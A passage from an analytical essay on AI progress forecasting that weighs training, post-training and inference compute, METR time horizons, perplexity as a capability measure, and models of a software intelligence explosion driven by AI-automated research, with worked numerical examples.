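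DeepSeek was short of compute only compared with its richest competitors. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. Josephson argues that DeepSeek-V3's most important techniques work best at large scale. So the model shows that a company can catch up using a tenth of the leader's compute, but it isn't an example of progress without growth in compute.

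A broader test is the gap between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open models have often matched expensive closed ones in less than a year.

In the worked example, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude. A developer with the leader's algorithms but a tenth of its compute would then be 1 / 1.08 ≈ 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months. Three months of growth is a factor of only 1.9, so if the developer were just three months behind, something else would have to make up the remaining factor of about 5.

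Better algorithms may explain how followers catch up, but followers also have advantages that leaders don't. They know from the start which approaches work, and they can train on the leading models' answers, which is called distillation. Distillation helps a developer reach a level of ability that already exists, so its success isn't evidence of how fast the leaders would have progressed with less hardware. Companies also keep their strongest models private for a time, which makes the measured lag between leaders and followers shorter than the real one.

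How much compute appears to matter also depends on the test. On any test with a maximum score, models must eventually bunch together near the top, even if one developer's compute grows much faster than another's. Fogelson and colleagues show that the result can be very different on a scale with no maximum. Under Chinchilla's scaling law, halving a model's rate of mistakes takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 98% to 99% correct adds only one point to a test score, but it halves the mistakes, and an engineer who wants to leave a model working alone on long tasks might find that well worth paying for. A short lag on ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

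### The worked example with hardware frozen

If training runs stayed at their present size, only algorithmic progress could close the millionfold gap. At the threefold yearly gain in the worked example, that would take

years = 6 / 0.477 ≈ 12.6

instead of 5.6. At 1.4-fold a year, or 0.146 orders of magnitude, it would take 41 years. The lower rate is roughly what Gundlach's results suggest for small training runs. A twentyfold gain over 11 years is 1.3-fold a year, and Cunningham's team put the figure at 1.5.

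| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source of the rate | Years with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| ×10 | Epoch AI, best guess of February 2026 | 6.0 |
| ×6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 7.7 |
| ×3 | Worked example | 12.6 |
| ×1.5 | Cunningham and colleagues, for small training runs | 34 |
| ×1.4 | Between the two small-scale figures | 41 |

The top three rates all come from years in which compute was growing fast, so they are probably too high for a world in which that growth has stopped. The size of the error depends on how much of the progress was scale-dependent. The bottom two rates are probably too low, because they come from models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, while a freeze today would leave developers with more than 10²⁶. A new method like the transformer, if discovered then, would produce its large-scale gain almost immediately. Researchers would also start looking for different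 kinds of improvement, as Cunningham's team suggests.

Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute makes no difference to the date while compute keeps growing fourfold a year, because the supply gains 1.08 orders of magnitude a year either way. It does matter when compute growth slows. Suppose that of the 0.48 orders of magnitude algorithms add each year, 0.15 would continue without any growth in compute and the other 0.33 scales with that growth. If compute then grows only twofold a year, the total falls to 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.165, or about 0.61, and the gap closes in 9.8 years. That is about midway between the 7.7 years if algorithmic progress is fully independent of compute and the 11.1 years if it depends entirely on compute.

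## Reasoning models and the trouble with a single measure of compute

Forecasts from training compute assume that nearly all of a model's compute goes into learning to predict text. That was true of most language models until September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers give it an extra kind of training to make those steps useful, and writing them out adds to the computation each answer takes.

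### How a reasoning model learns

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. They then give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. This process, called reinforcement learning, is part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

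In one common method, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Habits such as checking a result become more common if they lead to right answers more often, and nobody has to show the model how to reason.

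If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The chance of at least one success in eight is only 0.8% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but 57% for one that succeeds once in ten. Reinforcement learning therefore works much better once pretraining has made the model fairly capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in the company's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-4's skill at using written-out reasoning prompted the work on reasoning models.

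Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer, and about 10¹⁶ if it produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Its training compute doesn't include any of this hundredfold increase. If training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, producing 600 million of the longer answers would take as much compute as training did.

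### GPT-5's smaller training run

Until GPT-5, each new numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many useful tasks.

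Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5. With the new methods, a developer could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, or by 0.96 orders of magnitude. Effective compute in the worked example grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, so a forecaster who looked only at the size of the training run would think the developer had lost 11 months of progress. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies from test to test.

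OpenAI could in principle have given a model as large as GPT-4.5 the same post-training as GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, good training problems take time to collect, and Anthropic was ahead in programming. The final training run also uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

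Small training runs continued after GPT-5. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train. That figure is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

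### A new idea or a new way to spend compute

People with the insight view can point out that reasoning models changed the trend and that nobody could have predicted this from a graph of training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress. Three had accelerated, and two separate straight lines fitted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Performance jumped when reasoning models appeared and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on this index, compared with 6 for ordinary models.

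In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the index accelerated in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Developers also changed several things at about the same time, so researchers can't use the data to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers.

People who hold the raw-power view can reply that reinforcement learning matters mainly because it gives developers another way to turn compute into ability. Epoch AI found that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Progress also remained fairly regular after the jump. OpenAI released its first reasoning models only 18 months after GPT-4, so the method appeared soon after models were good enough to benefit from it.

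This last argument is the best one, but it depends on the assumption that earlier models were not good enough. Researchers could test this by applying modern reinforcement learning to a model with GPT-3's size and training data. If that model learned to reason well, the necessary hardware existed about four years before the method did, and the raw-power view would be wrong about this case. If it failed no matter how much reinforcement learning it received, and only models close to GPT-4 succeeded, the insight view would be wrong, because pretraining compute would have determined when reasoning models became possible.

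The two views also predict different things once post-training is no longer a small share of training compute. At tenfold growth every four months, post-training goes from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it again doubles the compute for the whole training run. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that this growth probably couldn't last much more than a year. If rapid growth from a small base caused the acceleration, progress should slow once that growth ends, unless developers start increasing their total compute faster. If progress stays fast without such an increase, better methods or data must be responsible.

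### Time horizons and the growth of compute

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes half the time. In METR's original data, before it revised the measure, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. By then, the horizon of the best public models had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. That increase implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's own rate, but the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

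| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, original trend | 2019–2025 | ×3.3 | 0.52 |
| Time horizon, latest trend | reported November 2026 | ×10 | 1.00 |
| Training compute, largest language models | since 2020 | ×5 | 0.70 |
| Training compute, most of the best-performing models | GPT-4 to September 2025 | under ×1.6 | under 0.19 |
| Post-training compute for reasoning | estimate from 2025 | ×1,000 | 3.00 |
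| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023–2026 | ×4 | 0.60 |
| Requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models, per business user | April–November 2026 | ×8 if continued for a year | 0.92 |

Training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. Companies were buying more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown more slowly since 2024 than it did in 2023, so total supply didn't accelerate either.

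Post-training compute grew fast enough to explain a burst of progress in 2024 and 2025. Inference compute may have contributed too, but developers publish little about it. The figure for growth in requests comes from OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, which doesn't give the computation per request. If answers also became longer, inference compute grew faster than the table suggests.

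A rough calculation shows how much is left to explain. Between 2019 and 2025, training compute and algorithms together added about 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, while the time horizon gained 0.52. If that ratio still holds, a horizon that grows tenfold a year requires

1.00 × 1.18 / 0.52 ≈ 2.3 orders of magnitude a year

Physical compute for the largest training runs accounts for 0.70 orders of magnitude of this a year. Reinforcement learning, longer answers, better data and better algorithms would have to account for the other 1.6, a fortyfold gain every year. The ratio may well have changed, though. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can work for much longer, even if it is only slightly better at each step.

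By late 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared. This counts against the idea that reasoning models gave only a temporary boost, but pretraining had also started to improve again by then. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's 2026 pretraining gains mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Anthropic said the advances it could identify behind another large jump, its Mythos Preview model, came from people rather than AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, adds that Anthropic probably increased training compute. Compute therefore accounts for some of the acceleration, but the published figures are too incomplete to say how much.

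### How far time horizons can be trusted

METR measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the rest. Its upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, such an error shifts a forecast date by only about four months. The choice of tasks matters more, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and most of METR's tasks can be checked this way.

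Other tests show slower progress. Epoch AI's fourth measure, which gave models unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, had not accelerated, though it covered only about a year of models released before reasoning models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

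OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A simple logistic curve through each month's two figures gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which implies a doubling about every five months. This is very approximate because each curve is based on only two points.

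Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data like these show that forecasts based on METR's graph are badly misleading. The length of the horizon supports this criticism, since two hours is less than a tenth of 27. The growth rate supports it less well, at least at a 50% success rate. Naam used a stricter 80% standard and found a much wider gap. Anyone forecasting real research should therefore start from a much shorter horizon than METR's but still expect it to lengthen quickly.

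### Perplexity and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to set shared limits on development. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.39, and is the same as the error in a scaling law for text.

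OpenAI's main test set is its own code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on it, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. In natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Because probabilities multiply across tokens, the third model gives the correct text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does over 100 tokens.

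Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Forecasters who use compute have the same difficulty predicting which abilities will appear at their threshold.

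OpenAI's leaders call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, though they want to use it alongside other evaluations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the perplexity of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by a Chinese technology site, gives the figures:

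| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while perplexity hardly changed. Ordinary models, gaining 6 points a year, would have taken more than three and a half years to improve that much, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o. A limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved at almost the same perplexity, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

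Pachocki had already acknowledged that written-out reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan's figures show how much perplexity misses, but they don't show that pretraining has stopped mattering. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, so perplexity missed most of the progress up to late 2025 but showed a large change in 2026.

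Comparing scores is difficult even for pretraining. If a model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token, its total error is 900. If another model has the same total error but splits the text into 900 tokens, it scores 1.00, although it predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed how its models split text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may explain part of the flat stretch in its curve. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic also measures perplexity on different data from OpenAI, and that Kaplan says only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

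### What to count instead

A forecaster should track pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute separately, and estimate how efficiently developers use each. The three have different limits. Reinforcement learning needs a supply of suitable problems as well as chips, and users pay for inference every time they run a model. By October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users at least $23,000. A forecaster should therefore state how much a task may cost, because a system that can do a job only with enormous inference compute may not change the economy for some time.

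Forecasters also need to measure what models can do, and to report results separately for work that a program can check and work that requires judgement. A combined score is useful for spotting a change in the trend, but most of its tests may be ones where reinforcement learning raises scores fastest.

Keeping the inputs separate helps a forecaster distinguish a one-off gain from a lasting change in the growth rate. Suppose reasoning methods add one order of magnitude of effective compute to the worked example over two years, then add nothing more. The other inputs must supply the remaining five orders of magnitude, which takes 5 / 1.08 ≈ 4.6 years from the start. A forecaster who assumes the gain will continue at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year gets 6 / 1.58 ≈ 3.8 years. That forecast is about ten months too early, and the error grows to more than two and a half years if the gap is twelve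 orders of magnitude.

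## Whether better algorithms can carry progress without more hardware

AI could cause a lasting rise in the growth rate if it improves the algorithms that produce better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A company can improve its algorithms on the chips it already has, so this feedback loop could operate without new chips, which sceptics often point out take years to design and manufacture. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without additional hardware or human researchers. If one began, forecasters could no longer predict progress from the growth of computing power.

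### Doublings that speed up or slow down

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies of it. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest discoveries have already been made. If it takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

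Economists describe the same process with an equation for how fast a technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of the software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate = δ × R^λ / A^β

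With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same and growth slows as A rises. Once AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because the chips can run twice as many copies of an AI that is twice as efficient. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which increases over time if λ is larger than β.

The return to research, r, is the ratio λ / β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above one, doubling research more than doubles the AI workforce, so the next doubling of software comes sooner. If r is below one, the workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of the problems, and each doubling takes longer. If we ignore duplicated research, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 63% as long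 when r is 3 and 135% as long when r is 0.7.

### The worked example with feedback

The millionfold gap in the worked example consists of six tenfold gains. With hardware fixed and algorithms improving threefold a year, the first takes 1 / 0.477 ≈ 2.1 years. If each later one takes 80% as long as the last, the total is

2.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) ≈ 7.7 years

If each takes 125% as long as the last, the total is about 24 years. The 80% case corresponds to a return of 1.11 and the 125% case to a return of 0.91, so a fairly small difference in the return triples the wait. Both totals assume the loop is already running at full strength, but people still do much of the research.

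Even the accelerating version takes longer than the original 5.6 years with growing hardware, because it starts slowly. Eth and Davidson expect a much faster start, arguing that companies will be able to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. For illustration, they suppose that software doubles in the first month, whereas the first doubling in the worked example takes about seven and a half months.

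| Each tenfold gain takes | Return to research | Years to close the gap, starting at threefold a year | Time to close the gap, starting with a doubling in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% as long as the last | 1.11 | 7.7 | 11 months |
| as long as the last | 1.00 | 12.6 | 20 months |
| 125% as long as the last | 0.91 | 24 | 3.4 years |

A fast start with a return below one closes the gap sooner than a slow start with a return above one. Whether the return exceeds one, the question that takes up most of the literature, therefore matters less for predicting dates than it seems to. Even a loop that is slowing down could produce several years' worth of progress in its first year.

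The equation can't hold forever, because in the 80% case with the slow start, software would become infinitely good after 10.5 years. The return must fall at some point. Eth and Davidson think there is plenty of room before that happens, because training already takes far more computation than a brain performs while a person grows up, about 500 times as much for Grok 4. Even allowing for what evolution built into the brain, this gap makes it unlikely that today's methods are close to a ceiling.

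### Estimating the return

Researchers can estimate the return on research effort by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of that effort. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from several fields. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For image recognition, which they consider the most relevant, the 90% interval ran from 0.8 to 2.4. They settled on a range of about 1 to 4 after allowing for up to a doubling from improvements made after pretraining and up to another doubling from new abilities.

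The two adjustments are guesses, and without them the estimates are much closer to one. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing, so the return may be lower if hardware stays fixed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of compute.

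An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its share of the work ever faster, but the project still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips over them, so the automated workforce doesn't grow.

Tadepalli gives each condition its own return, and both must exceed one. For efficiency, the calculation uses continuous yearly growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency, or about 2.5-fold a year, and 0.86 for research staff at leading companies, or about 2.4-fold:

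efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The capability return starts from METR's time horizon, which had been doubling every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to training compute. The next step is to convert longer horizons into a larger share of research. Using tasks that METR had timed people doing, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the remaining hours of human work, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.31. A final factor of 0.39 allows for the fact that plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others:

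capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli's own figure is 3.45. The 95% intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so the data are compatible with either condition failing. In 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a range of plausible values, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on which ranges one considers plausible.

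The more reliable finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. The interval for efficiency is also wide enough to include very different rates of progress. If efficiency were the only constraint and researchers never duplicated work, a return of 2.52 would make each tenfold gain take a quarter as long as the last, while a return of 0.45 would make each take 17 times as long.

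Much of this uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. To estimate this rate, Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, and split the rest among three estimates from training. One of the three counts only improvements that help equally at any scale and implies 9% a year. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

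The figure used for growth in research effort is equally questionable. The efficiency figures mostly describe the whole field, but Tadepalli divides them by staff growth at a few leading companies. Research and engineering staff across the sector have grown only about 23% a year, according to a figure that Tadepalli cites but doesn't use. Dividing by that rate gives an efficiency return of about 4.4. Staff growth at the leading companies may still be the better denominator if they do most of the important work, but the simulations didn't include any rate close to 23%.

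Tadepalli's model also counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers. It leaves out the compute for training new models and for testing ideas, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop an explosion.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers need chips to find out whether their ideas work. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, more of either can largely make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below one, whichever is scarcer limits progress.

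Suppose compute and researchers start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers with no extra compute. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending towards compute. Whitfill and Wu found that they did, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

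Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case an explosion could happen only if improvements became easier to find as they accumulated, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

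Neither estimate is strong. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments, which is the quantity the second estimate is about. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of one, when they calculated the price of compute differently, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

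The disagreement is over how large an experiment must be to be useful. Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms, experiments need less computing power, so fixed hardware can run more of them each year. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, useful experiments must keep pace with the company's best model. Suppose a company can run 1,000 experiments a year, each a thousandth the size of its best model's training run. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, it can run 10,000 experiments as powerful as the old ones. But its best model also becomes ten times as powerful, so the company can still run only 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the new model's power.

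Small experiments are sometimes enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson also expect automated researchers to plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and concentrate on methods that need little training. But small experiments misled OpenAI about the balance between model size and data, and the largest measured gains of the past decade depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, which suggests that thinking harder is not a good replacement for experiments.

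A company could test this by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents as the extra researchers. They also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Nobody has published such a test yet, and the historical data are too weak to rule out either answer.

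### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the effect of AI on research today. In their main model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research on algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

They take the first number to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. The third number comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 15 points, or 6.5 in the units of their formula. The second number must therefore be at least 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

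The best available evidence suggests that the effect has been smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since staff were judging their own work and engineers' tasks are only part of research.

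An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, however, and the latest points may be worth much more than the first. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. METR then studied Anthropic using unpublished company data. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the earlier model, co-wrote the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* with three others, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the main findings: faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and the authors guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

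This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter. It doesn't show that the loop would continue on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's compute was still growing at its usual rate while AI sped up the research. Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has been costing more and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Every version of the growth equation already assumes that ideas get harder to find, and whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly they do.

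### Algorithms that AI has found

The clearest examples of AI producing new ideas come from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled two famous questions about algorithms. One was how few operations are needed to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, and decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 and proved that no method can do better.

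The other question was about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the values. Most experts had assumed that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) covers the OpenAI proof that it doesn't. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives another proof, and an internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm without human input.

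People with the insight view have long pointed out that a faster machine doesn't by itself reveal a shortcut through a problem. Here, systems that companies built with enormous computing power did find the shortcuts. This is a serious problem for the view that only people supply insight, and at an unpredictable pace. It doesn't make the supply of ideas fully predictable from compute, though, because nobody had forecast which problems would be solved at which scale. Also, a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is right, but someone has to train a model to find out whether a new way of training AI works, and the model has to be large if the benefit appears only at large scale.

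Nor does a better exponent necessarily make training cheaper. An exponent describes how the cost grows for very large matrices and leaves out the constant that multiplies it. If the constant for the new method is k times that of the ordinary one, the new method wins only when

n^0.75 > k

The matrices in a large language model are often around 10,000 numbers wide, and 10,000^0.75 is 1,000. If k were 100, the new method would need a tenth of the operations. If k were a million, it would save operations only for matrices more than 100 million wide, each of which would hold far more numbers than any existing model has parameters. The methods behind the earlier exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them. A practical method would also have to suit chips designed for ordinary multiplication, avoid moving too much data in and out of memory, and keep rounding errors small.

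Even a perfect method would speed up only part of the work. If multiplying matrices takes 90% of training time, doing it instantly would make training only ten times as fast, because the other 10% would remain. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to produce "growth spurts", in which progress jumps where AI is good at finding improvements and then stalls on the parts it can't improve. Some parts can also be improved only so far. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, and the proof about matrices rules out any exponent below 9/4.

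The 3-SAT result is further from practice. Training a language model doesn't involve solving 3-SAT, and a running time that grows more slowly than an exponential can still grow very fast. For example, a hypothetical method that takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps would beat every exponential method on large enough problems, but with 1,000 variables it would still take about 50,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Existing programs solve many much larger practical problems because those problems contain patterns that make them easier.

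Neither result is known to have made a training run cheaper. The practical gains that companies have measured are much smaller. Whitfill and Wu report that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. At the worked example's rate of threefold a year, ordinary algorithmic progress would produce that gain in a little over three days. METR has also tested how far agents can speed up the training of a small GPT-2-style model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but had nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, whereas human experts kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed.

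These gains could still add up, and a real thousandfold saving on training would be a major exception. With hardware frozen, it would equal more than six years of progress in the worked example. But a theorem about the best possible exponent is weak evidence that such a saving is near.

### Two forecasts and what they rely on

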